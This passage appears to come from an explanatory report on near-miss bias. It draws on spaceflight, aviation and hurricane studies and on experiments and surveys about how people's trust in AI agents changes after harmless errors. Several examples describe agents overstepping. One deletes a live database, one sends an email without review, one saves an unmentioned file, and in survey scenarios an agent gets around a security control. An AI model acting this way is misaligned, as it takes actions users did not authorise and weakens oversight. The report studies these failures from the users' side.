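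Real homeowners have even more reason than the rover's drivers to be reassured by a near-miss, because a house that has stayed dry through three floods may stand on slightly higher ground than its neighbors. Calling this a bias therefore depends on people understanding that luck saved them. Dillon says in the press release that people may acknowledge the role of chance but still come to see the good outcome as "more of a sure thing". If she is right, the shop owner might be falsely reassured even after being told that a stray copy on a laptop saved the data.

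The insurance study also suggests that near-miss bias could make people take fewer precautions without delegating more, which a researcher who measured only delegation could miss. Flood insurance limits the loss after a flood, much as a backup limits the loss after an agent's mistake. A shop owner who has had a lucky escape might give the agent the same work as before but put off paying for a proper backup because the shop seems to manage without one. That owner would be taking more risk than one who bought the backup because the escape frightened them.

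Computer security is the closest of these settings to software agents. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) asked people to choose between safer and riskier responses to a situation. Their first experiment varied whether the person had already had a near-miss and whether the options were presented as gains or losses. When the options were presented as gains, people who had already had a near-miss were more likely to choose the safer response, which is the opposite of the rover result.

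The second experiment presented all the options as losses, and the earlier experience was a false alarm, a near-miss or an attack that had destroyed data. People were most inclined to play safe after the real loss, less so after the near-miss and least after the false alarm. Whether a near-miss makes people careless therefore depends on whether it is compared with a real loss or a false alarm.

*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) lists the security study among those that report more risk-taking after a near-loss. That description fits the study's comparison with a real loss but not its first experiment. When a user learns of an AI agent's harmless error, the relevant comparison is usually with no error rather than with a harmful one. On that comparison, the security study gives more reason to expect caution than carelessness.

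This is still only one study, and it measured what people say they would do. A security scenario also involves an attacker, who will presumably try again, whereas a user may think of an agent's mistake as a one-off, particularly if the agent apologizes and fixes it.

### Near-losses with real money

Dillon and Tinsley wrote both the rover and the hurricane studies, and most of their participants made decisions about hypothetical dangers, such as whether to evacuate before a storm described in a questionnaire. The rover game partly addressed this by offering students payoffs, but the sums in such games are small. Tests by other researchers with real losses are therefore useful, and the one by Heinrich and colleagues did not find the same effect.

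In a laboratory in Essen, 160 people traded insurance against losses on a roulette wheel with 18 fields. One field cost an uninsured player 18 units of experimental money, or €14.40, and the other 17 cost nothing. The researchers counted a stop on either field next to the losing one as a near-loss. After 18 rounds, they picked one at random and paid people according to its result, about €20 on average.

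Some participants named a price for the insurance, and a random draw decided whether the trade went through. Nobody gains by naming a false price under this procedure, so the price shows what the insurance is worth to each person. These prices did not change significantly after a near-loss, when the wheel stopped next to a losing outcome, which suggests that near-losses made people neither bolder nor more cautious.

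Other participants traded insurance directly with each other, and they became a little more cautious after a near-loss. Buyers offered about 0.26 units more, compared with an average bid of roughly 2.2 across the experiment. Sellers also asked for slightly more, though that change was less certain. Heinrich and colleagues think traders may have been reacting to what they expected other traders to do. But market prices did not differ significantly from those in a version where people saw each other's prices without trading, so social influence could also have contributed.

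The experiment seriously challenges the idea that near-misses generally make people bolder, but it is not a repeat of the rover study. Only 16 buyers named a price without seeing anyone else's, and the average participant saw two near-losses. With so few observations, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in what people would pay.

Unlike the rover and the flooded house, the wheel also had no room for hidden strengths. Everyone could see that it had 18 fields and that one of them was bad, so a narrow escape could not suggest that the wheel was safer than it looked. A rover, however, might have strong wheels, and a shop might have good backups. We would therefore expect near-miss bias at a roulette table if it comes from a mere feeling of having got away with something, but not if it comes from giving hidden strengths too much credit.

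There is some evidence for a feeling of that kind. Heinrich and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2017), who also used a roulette wheel and real incentives, found that people became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it stopped just past it. The odds on the next spin were the same in both cases, but the loss seems to be still approaching when the wheel stops just short of it, and already avoided when the wheel has passed it.

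## Near-misses in spaceflight, aviation and hurricanes

Outside the laboratory, people who misread a near-miss can lose a spacecraft, an aircraft or a house. If near-miss bias disappeared at such high stakes, it would matter much less when people give AI agents serious work. Field evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment because researchers can't assign near-misses at random, but it comes from people who had strong reasons to judge the danger correctly.

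### Two space shuttles

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in 1986 because hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal. In 2003 another shuttle, Columbia, broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Both crews died. NASA had known for years about the eroding rings and the loose foam.

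Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *System Effects* explains both accidents through normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from safe practice because nothing bad has come of it yet. Her 1996 book on Challenger popularized the idea, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The shuttle's design did not allow for any O-ring erosion, so the first eroded ring showed that something was wrong. Engineers studied it, concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage, and kept flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) calls that decision a turning point. From then on, engineers took new erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. When worse erosion also did no harm, they accepted a wider range of damage. The Board found the same sequence in the history of the foam.

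Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect. A flight with damage often preceded one with less damage or none, which convinced engineers they had solved the problem. They attributed unusually severe damage to freak conditions that they thought would not recur, and they came to see recurring damage as normal.

In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three nights of unprecedented cold. Gas burned past the primary O-ring and reached the secondary one, and the joint nearly failed. Engineers realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings. But the secondary ring had survived, and they thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, so they put off the tests. A year later, on the eve of Challenger's launch, it was cold again and they still had no test data.

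NASA treated the secondary ring as a safeguard. It had once put the joint in its most serious risk category, but later moved it to a category for parts with a backup. The backup sat in the same joint and the same cold as the primary ring, so both could fail together. In the formula e × m, NASA took a series of stopped errors as evidence that m was low, without knowing whether what had stopped them would work in the cold.

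The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last launch. If every launch had carried a 4 percent chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 38 percent.

Participants in the Mars rover experiment apparently only felt safer, but NASA's staff lowered the official classification of the risk. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower status than earlier losses of foam from the same place. They also postponed the deadline for corrective action until after what turned out to be Columbia's last flight. Unlike one person's feeling of safety, an official classification can spread a mistake to others. Vaughan explains that senior administrators relied on the project teams' analyses, so each review before a launch confirmed the earlier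 judgment.

Schedule pressure also influenced these decisions. NASA needed to keep to its launch schedule to secure its yearly funding from Congress, and a manager with a launch date has a motive to judge a flaw acceptable whatever past near-misses seem to show. We therefore cannot tell from the shuttle histories how much of the risk-taking came from near-miss bias.

### What an inquiry into a disaster cannot count

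The histories also cannot show how often near-misses mislead people, because investigators chose which histories to study after the shuttles had crashed. NASA always stopped flying to correct problems that clearly threatened to destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. Because NASA acted on those warnings, no disaster inquiry followed. Every mission also produced many anomalies that engineers accepted, and most of them caused no disaster.

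Suppose engineers accept 100 flaws and are wrong about two, each of which causes an accident. The inquiries will cover only those two flaws and will find that engineers misread a series of near-misses each time. Someone who reads only the inquiries could easily conclude that engineers usually misread near-misses, even though they were right about the other 98 flaws. To estimate the real rate, a researcher would also need data on those 98 and on the flaws that engineers fixed. Records written before anyone knew the outcome, such as NASA's anomaly reports, come closer to providing this.

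The Board recognized the danger of hindsight. During the Challenger inquiry, the physicist Richard Feynman had compared launching with known problems to playing Russian roulette. The Board objected that a roulette player knows death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and each decision seemed correct. Vaughan agreed with the Board about Columbia, but she worked on its staff, so her agreement is not independent support.

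### Airlines

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and avoided much of this selection problem by including incidents that did not lead to accidents. They used a statistical method for counts of events and gave each airline its own baseline, so that they would not mistake an airline that had always been safe for one that had learned.

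Airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also became safer after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

Airlines paid attention to near-misses such as fires on board and ice on the wings, but did not look closely at events such as a plane rolling on the runway when it should have stopped, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). The BYU study also counted faulty cockpit displays, congested taxiways and false alarms as near-misses, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline 'near misses' could improve safety* (2016).

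In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Peter Madsen explains more exactly that airlines learned from a near-miss only if it fell into a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents before. So the danger was obvious largely because of an earlier disaster. This is a weakness in any new field, where people have no past accident to alert them before the first serious one of its kind. Users of AI agents have a short history to draw on, and new tools and permissions probably add kinds of error that have not yet hurt anyone.

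The airline result is milder than near-miss bias. People who knew about the rover's earlier near-misses took more risk, while Madsen and colleagues found only that airlines failed to improve after the less alarming events. Airlines may have ignored those events, or they may have examined them and found little to fix, since a false alarm in the cockpit may have little to do with what causes crashes.

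Madsen and colleagues also cite an accident that looks more like the laboratory effect. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 came in to Burbank, California, on a steep, fast approach. It went through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. This kind of approach had worked before, even though the runway was short for that type of aircraft. Investigators concluded that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident. Like the shuttle histories, though, this case attracted attention because it ended badly.

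Near-misses can be ambiguous even when researchers count them carefully. Madsen and colleagues discuss a month of surveillance data from four US airports, in which aircraft on the ground came within three seconds of a possible collision 40 times without colliding.

| Airport | Times within three seconds of a collision | Interactions between aircraft | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
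| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |

Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's record means that a collision is more likely there or that the airport is better at keeping planes close together safely. Georgetown University reports that near-collisions were 31 percent more frequent in Atlanta than in Minneapolis, but on these figures Atlanta's rate is slightly lower than Minneapolis's. Memphis has by far the highest rate, but it is based on only five events. The rates measure how often dangerous situations arise, not how often they end in a collision. After forty such situations without a collision, the chance that the next one ends in a collision could still be as high as about 7 percent.

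### Hurricane Dorian

De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida over five days in 2019, as the storm approached. Dorian reached Category 5, the top of the scale, but did not make landfall in Florida. Several months later, 255 of the same people answered a second survey.

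Their average score for worry about flooding fell from 2.6 to 2.4. Their concern about the consequences of a flood, their estimate of its yearly probability and the damage they expected did not change significantly. The drop in worry had a p-value of 0.017, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.7 percent of the time if nothing had changed. That is fairly weak evidence, because it was the only significant result out of four and would narrowly fail a common correction for running several tests, which sets the limit at 1.25 percent.

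The pattern matches Dillon and Tinsley's split between perceived risk and estimated probability. But de Wolf and colleagues compared worry during an emergency with worry months later and had no survey from before the storm, so worry may simply have returned to its usual level. The first survey supports this explanation, because people who answered when the hurricane was stronger tended to be more worried but did not rate a flood as more probable. If worry rises with the immediate danger, we would expect it to fall once the danger has passed, even if people drew no lesson from the escape.

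People's sense of personal risk also declines over time after hurricanes that do hit, according to *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior*, which used five surveys of 2,774 people in Texas and Florida between 2017 and 2022. To demonstrate near-miss bias, researchers would need to show that it declines faster or further after a miss than after a hit.

Also, one in four people in the first Dorian survey did not know that the hurricane could affect their area. Dorian was hardly a near-miss for them under Dillon's definition, which requires a real expectation of disaster.

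People were also more willing to take risks in general in the second survey. Their average risk aversion fell from 3.9 to 2.8 on an 11-point scale. This change was much clearer than the drop in worry, but the lack of an earlier survey also limits this result. De Wolf and colleagues do not report whether people changed their plans to buy insurance or protect their homes, so their results cannot show whether the escape made anyone less careful.

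### Evacuating twice for storms that missed

In *Crying Wolf* (1998), the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied what people did when one hurricane had missed them and another approached. In 1996, the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms made landfall in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, the researchers interviewed 271 residents of two coastal towns in South Carolina, approaching them outside large stores.

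They found that 42 percent had evacuated for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, the stronger storm, and that 76 percent had made the same choice both times. If all three figures cover the same people, about 39 percent left both times, 21 percent left only for Fran and 3 percent left only for Bertha. So more than nine in ten of those who left for Bertha left again for Fran, even though Bertha had missed.

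Near-miss bias applies more directly to the people who stayed during Bertha, since they had ignored a warning and come through safely, much like the rover that drove through storms. But over a third of them left for Fran. This is good evidence against a strong near-miss effect, but it doesn't rule out a weaker one, because Fran was the stronger storm and even more people might have left if Bertha had never threatened the coast.

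Dow and Cutter also asked whether people would evacuate for another hurricane. About a third said yes, 48 percent said it depended, and 21 percent said no. Few of those who said no mentioned the storms that had missed. Their most common reason was that they thought their home was safe, or at least safer than anywhere else.

An escape could still have influenced that answer. Of the people who said no, 81 percent had stayed for both hurricanes. Two storms without serious harm could make a house seem safe even if its owner never mentions them as a reason. Dow said she was concerned about how people judged the safety of their homes. But the people who left and those who stayed did not differ in their previous experience of hurricane threats, and they probably would have if such experiences generally made people overconfident.

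### Visible danger and harmless events

The field evidence suggests that a near-miss reassures people mainly when the danger is hard to see. NASA grounded the shuttle for a cracked fuel duct but kept flying with eroded O-rings, and airlines learned more from fires than from planes that rolled when they should have stopped. When an agent deletes a live database, the danger is as obvious as a fire, so its owner will probably take the error seriously even if a backup saves the data. The owner is more likely to overlook smaller errors, such as a wrong file that a test rejects or an email sent to a dead address, and these are presumably much more common.

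It also matters whether anyone investigates a harmless event, and how thoroughly. NASA's engineers repeatedly discussed the rings and the foam in pre-launch reviews but, according to the Board, they understood what was happening and never why. An owner who restores the database and goes back to work has learned even less. To judge the next deletion, the owner needs to know why the agent chose the wrong database and whether the backup would have worked if the agent had deleted something else.

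## Experiments in which people see an AI make mistakes

Unlike the people in the rover and hurricane experiments, the owner of the invented shop has seen a machine make a mistake. Many experiments suggest that people rely less on a machine after seeing one. These experiments differ in the consequences of the error and in who caught it, and some asked people only to rate their trust, not to decide whether to delegate again.

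### The first algorithm aversion experiments

The 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. In the first, people used facts from business students' applications to predict how successful each student had been compared with classmates. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 practice predictions and saw the correct answer after each one. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, earning $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

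People who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it, as were those in the other three studies that varied whether people saw the model's results. In two of these three, both about airline passenger numbers, the human predictions were off by almost twice as much as the model's. Seeing a human's mistakes did not significantly reduce how often people chose the human.

The practice errors did no harm because only the later predictions counted towards pay. Unlike the shop's deletion, they were never stopped or undone, and the same error in the paid round could have cost the participant money.

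People who had expected more from a model that the researchers called sophisticated had reason to lose some confidence in it. In the first study, its predictions in the paid round were worth an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so fewer than one in five came close enough to earn a dollar. But people's own predictions were worth even less, $1.38 on average, so switching to them was a mistake.

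Giving up the model also took no extra effort, because participants made their own predictions either way. Shop owners who stop delegating have to do the work themselves, so the same loss of confidence might change their behavior less.

### Smaller reactions in later experiments

Later research found limits to this aversion. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) reports that researchers have repeated the 2015 result in many settings, but that people sometimes prefer algorithms for tasks that seem objective. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will also use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its predictions, even slightly. An undo button might have a similar effect because it also gives users some control, although undoing a deletion is different from adjusting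 a prediction before it is used.

Erlei and colleagues asked 611 people to predict how much water two imaginary crops needed. For each crop, people could delegate the prediction to an AI that was more accurate than almost all of them. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people also delegated fewer predictions for the easier one, even though the AI's predictions for that crop were as good as possible. Errors on the easier crop did not reduce delegation on the harder one and, if anything, increased it. No real crop was at risk and nobody corrected the AI, but the experiment measured delegation itself rather than ratings of trust.

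The shop owner might likewise respond to a bad deletion by taking the mailings back from the AI. That could be sensible for the owner, but in the experiment the AI's performance on one crop could not be used to predict its performance on the other.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) had 240 people each work through 30 questions with the same AI, ten each on grammar, travel plans and pictures. The researchers scripted the AI to be right 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time on these tasks. For every question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to get the next question right.

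The researchers compared these estimates with the kind of Beta updating used in the shop example. They judged how firmly each person held a belief by asking what the person would think after one correct answer and after one wrong answer. People's beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the calculation called for. Someone might believe that the AI is right 70 percent of the time, as firmly as if they had seen ten answers. One wrong answer should lower that estimate to about 64 percent, but a person who moved half as far would lower it only to about 67 percent.

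Algorithm aversion implies that people should overreact to errors, but here they underreacted to evidence in general. Both could be true, because the figure of one half is an average over right and wrong answers. People may have reacted strongly to errors and barely at all to successes. But delegation followed these beliefs, which changed slowly, so one mistake probably did not make most people give up on the AI.

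A wrong answer from the AI presumably reduced participants' bonuses only if they had delegated that question. Participants who answered for themselves also saw what the AI would have answered, so they sometimes learned that they had escaped an error. Comparing people's next choices after errors that reduced their bonus and after errors they escaped would come fairly close to testing near-miss bias. Biswas and colleagues did not plan that comparison, and it would be hard to interpret because people who kept a question for themselves probably already trusted the AI less, and they escaped the error more through their own decision than through luck.

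### Bidding for a tool after one, three or five errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how the number of errors affects use. In the study, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Before seeing each result, participants guessed whether the tool would succeed, and they earned 10 cents for each correct guess. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the ten attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

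Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool with instructions they wrote themselves. Each successful diagram earned them 50 cents. As in the insurance experiment in Essen, the price was set at random, which gave participants a reason to bid what the tool was worth to them. They saw the results of their own attempts only at the end, so the results could not influence later bids.

The table compares the average bids with what one attempt would be worth at the success rate that each group had seen.

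| Errors in ten attempts | Value of one attempt at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Participants bid less after seeing more errors, as the researchers had predicted, and both decreases were statistically significant. But the average bid fell by only 6 cents from the top row to the bottom, while the value of an attempt fell by 20 cents. Participants' doubts about their ability to write good instructions might explain why they bid low, but not why their bids fell so little. Someone who cut every value by 40 percent would have lowered their bid from $0.27 to $0.15, a drop of 12 cents.

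A drop this small is roughly what we would expect from cautious learners whose beliefs about AI before the study were as firm as if they had already watched it do about 25 similar tasks. Beliefs that firm are plausible, since many people had probably used AI tools before. The bids show no sign that people overreacted to errors.

Anthis and colleagues also predicted that failures on simple diagrams would reduce bids more than failures on complex ones, reasoning that a tool that fails at something easy is more surprising and harder to predict. The prediction failed. People bid an average of $0.23 after seeing errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after seeing errors on hard ones, a difference that could well be due to chance. They had also expected the gap to widen when people saw several errors, but it did not.

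These bids give little sign that users are especially unforgiving of blunders, such as deleting the wrong database, but there were two hints that they might be. People's ratings of how useful AI is to them changed slightly less favorably after errors on easy tasks. Also, among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. This second pattern came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

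The errors in the demonstration cost participants at most a missed 10-cent guess, and nobody caught or repaired them. Unlike most studies of trust, this one measured what people would then pay to use the tool. But because every group saw at least one error, the experiment can show that five errors are worse than one, but not whether people who see one harmless error rely on a tool more or less than people who see none.

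### One mistake in fourteen images

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) included some people who saw no errors. The 364 participants looked at 14 images that an AI had classified, while imagining that they were either military operators or social media moderators protecting children. For most participants, the AI made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous or unsuitable. The researchers varied when the mistake came and how severe it was, as judged by a separate group of 117 people.

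A minor mistake made almost no difference to trust. Average trust afterwards was between 3.24 and 3.30 out of 5, depending on when the mistake came. The two groups that saw no mistakes averaged 3.26 and 3.40, so groups can differ by 0.14 even without a mistake. But trust averaged 2.98 after a severe mistake on the first image and 2.72 after one on the last image.

Timing matters for an agent that repairs its own mistake, because the session then ends with a success. These results suggest that good work after an error may restore some of the lost trust. But the extra effect of a severe mistake coming late was no longer statistically significant in an analysis without the error-free groups. The significant drops also occurred only in the military scenario, not in the social media one.

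The scenarios were imaginary, so no error did any real harm, and a severe mistake was one that could have had terrible consequences. The researchers revealed the right answer after each image, and participants rated their trust without having to rely on the AI again. One participant wrote that one such mistake "could have ended lives", which is close to the vulnerable reading of a near-miss. The resilient reading would have been harder to reach, because nothing in the scenario had stopped the error.

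The results for minor mistakes count against a strong version of near-miss bias, in which people would trust an AI more after a harmless error than after none. They also suggest that users may not learn much from small errors. If each one leaves trust unchanged, a user could see dozens without becoming more careful. The wording may have contributed to this tolerance, because the researchers called an error "very minor" on a sample screen.

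### An error that someone catches in time

None of the studies so far included a safeguard. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested errors caught before they do harm in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, although a human made the error and the AI was sometimes the safeguard. The 157 participants played students planning a semester's courses with an adviser. In half of the groups, the student's choices included a course that broke the rules, and the adviser at first failed to notice.

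The adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked with an AI that checked everything automatically. All participants ended up with a valid schedule. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the adviser and how likely they were to use the same adviser again.

| Who or what checked the plan | Likely to reuse, no error | Likely to reuse, error caught | Drop |
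|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser, with a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| An AI, when the adviser asked | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| An AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The errors clearly lowered people's trust in the adviser and their willingness to return, even though they did no harm. Unlike the rover experiment, this one compared a caught error with no error, and the result is the opposite of near-miss bias. If people treat an agent as they treated this adviser, a deletion that a backup undoes would make them less willing to use the agent again.

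It is less clear whether an AI's visible correction made the drop smaller. The drop was smallest when the AI checked automatically, but the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant overall. The gap between the largest and smallest drops in the table is a little over twice its standard error, which would be significant if it were the only comparison. With about 26 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Kim and colleagues also found Bayesian evidence that the form of AI checking made no difference, but this compares the two AI arrangements only with each other, so it doesn't show whether having an AI is better than having none.

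If the pattern in the table is real, people would be responding to how dependable the safeguard is. That would be sensible, because an automatic check will run next time whatever the adviser does, while an adviser who asked for a check this time may forget to ask again.

Participants did not trust the AI significantly more when it caught the mistake. They also trusted the adviser and AI as a pair less after an error, on two of the three questions about the pair. Participants had seen the pair recover from a mistake, but they had only one task to judge by, so they could reasonably give the error more weight than the recovery.

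The result may not apply when a person or a backup catches an AI agent's mistake. People expect an adviser to know the rules, but they may expect more or less of software. The researchers also asked participants only what they thought they would do, and didn't have them choose an adviser again.

### An email that nobody can recall

Of these experiments, only the one in Pochampally, An and Chen's *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) involved an agent that took actions on a computer. Twenty computer science students at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They asked it to find a payment deadline, email a professor, compare internship offers, plan two days of work and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit.

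After each task, the students rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 5. The email task had the lowest average rating for trust, at 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. It also had the highest rating for wanting the agent to ask before acting, at 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent did something the user would not have authorized, even though it did the job competently. All 20 students said the riskiest part of the email task was that OpenClaw sent the message without showing it to them first. One student admitted having told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have paused for a review.

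Most students thought the email was adequate or good, but its average success rating was 3.70, while the other four tasks each averaged 4.30 or more. Poorer work could therefore explain some of the loss of trust. It is a less convincing explanation for the demand for approval, which was the main subject of the students' written comments.

High stakes alone do not seem to explain the reaction either. Choosing the wrong version of an assignment could hurt a student's grade, but that task had the lowest demand for approval. The agent only recommended a file, so the student could check it before submitting it. The researchers suggest that people reacted this way because the email went to someone else and could not be recalled. They acknowledge that the two tasks differed in several other ways, so the study cannot separate these causes.

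The researchers did not stage any error, and the agent used a test email account, so no harm followed. An email that goes out unreviewed and turns out fine is still somewhat like a near-miss, because nothing would have stopped a bad one. Good outcomes do not always reassure people. These students wanted more control, perhaps because the agent had made the danger obvious.

It is less clear whether the email changed their minds. Before the study, 15 of the 20 students were already worried about security and unintended actions. The researchers did not ask beforehand how much approval each student would want for an email, so the high rating may reflect an opinion they already held. The students also gave this rating without having to decide what to delegate next. Afterwards, nine said they would limit the agent to low-risk personal tasks, and seven said they would use it for many everyday tasks.

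Even a minor unexpected action bothered some of the students. When OpenClaw planned the schedule, it saved an extra file without mentioning it, and eight students expressed surprise. Such a file is easy to delete, but the students could not have known to look for it.

### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments includes a group who learn that only luck kept an AI's error from doing harm. Without such a group, researchers can't tell near-miss bias from a sensible response to a good safeguard.

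No experiment with AI agents appears to have compared errors that were harmless by luck with errors that a safeguard caught yet, at least among recent preprints. Mittal and colleagues surveyed agent users about whether they would delegate again after a failure, but did not compare these two kinds of error.

A direct test would require at least four groups, each giving the same agent the same job. For one group, the agent would delete the right data. For the other three, it would delete the live database. One of those three groups would recover the data from a tested backup, another would recover it from a copy that somebody happened to have, and the third would lose it. After learning what happened, everyone would decide what the agent could do next, such as which systems it could use and which actions needed approval.

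Strong near-miss bias would lead the lucky group to delegate more than the group that saw no error. Algorithm aversion would lead every group that saw the deletion to delegate less. The experiment could also detect a weaker bias that most trust surveys would miss, in which people saved by luck delegate less than before but still as much as people saved by the backup, although they have much less reason to feel safe. The researchers would have to ask people beforehand how often they expected the agent to make mistakes, because the right reaction depends on their expectations.

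Such a study would not have to be much larger than existing ones. Anthis and colleagues planned theirs to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the same difference between two of these groups, a study would need about 175 people per group, or 700 across all four. Making the loss feel real would probably be harder. People may not care much about an invented shop's database, so the agent would need to put something of their own at risk, such as an hour of their work or part of their pay.

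## What agent users report and do after harmless errors

Many people who use agents every day have seen them make harmless errors. Their survey answers, settings and public reactions show how they respond when the work is their own. This evidence is more realistic than the experiments but harder to interpret, because nobody assigned the errors at random and most of the evidence comes from people who still use agents.

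### Failures people had and failures they imagined

The survey by Mittal and colleagues comes closest to the question. To find out what can go wrong, they first collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out 6,623 complaints about how an agent had carried out a task, then sorted these into 23 types. The most common complaints were that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4 percent) and that it ignored an explicit instruction (13.0 percent).

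In July and August 2026, 73 people each rated five of these types, giving 365 ratings. Most used agents at least daily, and 45 percent worked in software engineering. For each type, they read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words, then said whether they had experienced such a failure. Participants who had experienced one described their most recent case, rated its seriousness from 1 to 5, and rated how likely they were afterwards to delegate similar tasks. The others answered the same questions about an imagined failure.

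| Experience with this type of failure | Ratings | Seriousness, compared with the top row | Willingness to delegate again, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had experienced it | 187 | | |
| Had not, but found it plausible | 114 | 0.60 higher | 0.87 lower |
| Had not, and did not expect it in their work | 64 | 0.84 higher | 0.98 lower |

People who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and were more willing to delegate again. Near-miss bias would produce this result, but the survey covered failures of every kind and did not separate the harmless ones. Its scenarios included a user catching and reverting stray edits and an agent permanently emptying a live database.

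Participants took some failures seriously. When an agent got around a security control, they rated the seriousness of the failure 4.24 on average and their willingness to delegate again only 2.14. This fits the airline evidence, in which people took near-misses seriously when the danger was obvious.

Among the participants Mittal and colleagues quote, two had clearly experienced harmless errors. One participant's agent went beyond its task. This person inspected all the changes, threw them away and redid the job by hand, then rated the failure "slightly serious" and was somewhat likely to delegate again. The other stopped an agent that was building something far too elaborate and didn't use its work. This person rated the failure "not at all serious" and was extremely likely to delegate again.

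Mittal and colleagues remark that these ratings do not reflect the amount of work involved. Both people had lost time, but they may have judged the failure by whether anything was broken. Even so, both tightened their supervision. The first now reads every change before accepting it and no longer relies on the agent's summary. The second doesn't let the agent write code until they have agreed on what it should do, and requires approval before it expands the task.

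So both would hand over the same tasks again, but give the agent less freedom. The survey asked only about the tasks, so a user who now checks every line could give the same answer as one who has stopped checking. More delegation could even be justified for the user who checks every line.

### Why experience might make a failure seem smaller

Much of the gap probably arose because the two groups rated different events. People with experience rated the latest failure they had encountered, while the others rated the scenario they were given. For example, the emptied database illustrated the type in which an agent departs from an agreed plan. Someone whose agent once skipped a minor step would count as experienced and would rate that skipped step, while someone without such a memory might picture a company losing its data. Mittal and colleagues allowed for differences between the 23 types, but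 that does not remove differences in severity within a type.

People can also report only the failures they noticed. Of the 23 types, participants expected the ones they rated most serious to be the hardest to notice. If an agent gets around a security control and nobody finds out, its user will honestly say it has never happened to them. The experienced group's answers are therefore skewed towards errors that somebody had a chance to stop.

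Mittal and colleagues interpret their result as an example of the description-experience gap, a pattern in research on risky choices. People give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. One reason is that a small personal sample often contains no example of a rare bad outcome. tianpan.co's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in production* (2025) reports that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions in one dataset were irreversible. If errors are spread evenly over all actions, a user who has seen 50 errors has about a two-in-three chance of never having seen an irreversible one.

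A user who has seen only a few errors, all harmless, may be too relaxed without having misread any of them. Someone with near-miss bias has misread an event. The two mistakes are hard to tell apart in a survey because both make people who have had only harmless errors feel safer. But a user whose sample is too small needs figures from other users, while one who misreads a near-miss needs to look again at what stopped the damage.

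Experienced users may also have found ways to cope. The most common longer-term change they described was giving the agent different instructions (36 percent). They suggested new instructions or more checking more often than people who had only imagined a failure, who were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Mittal and colleagues think that having a practical remedy makes a failure seem less severe.

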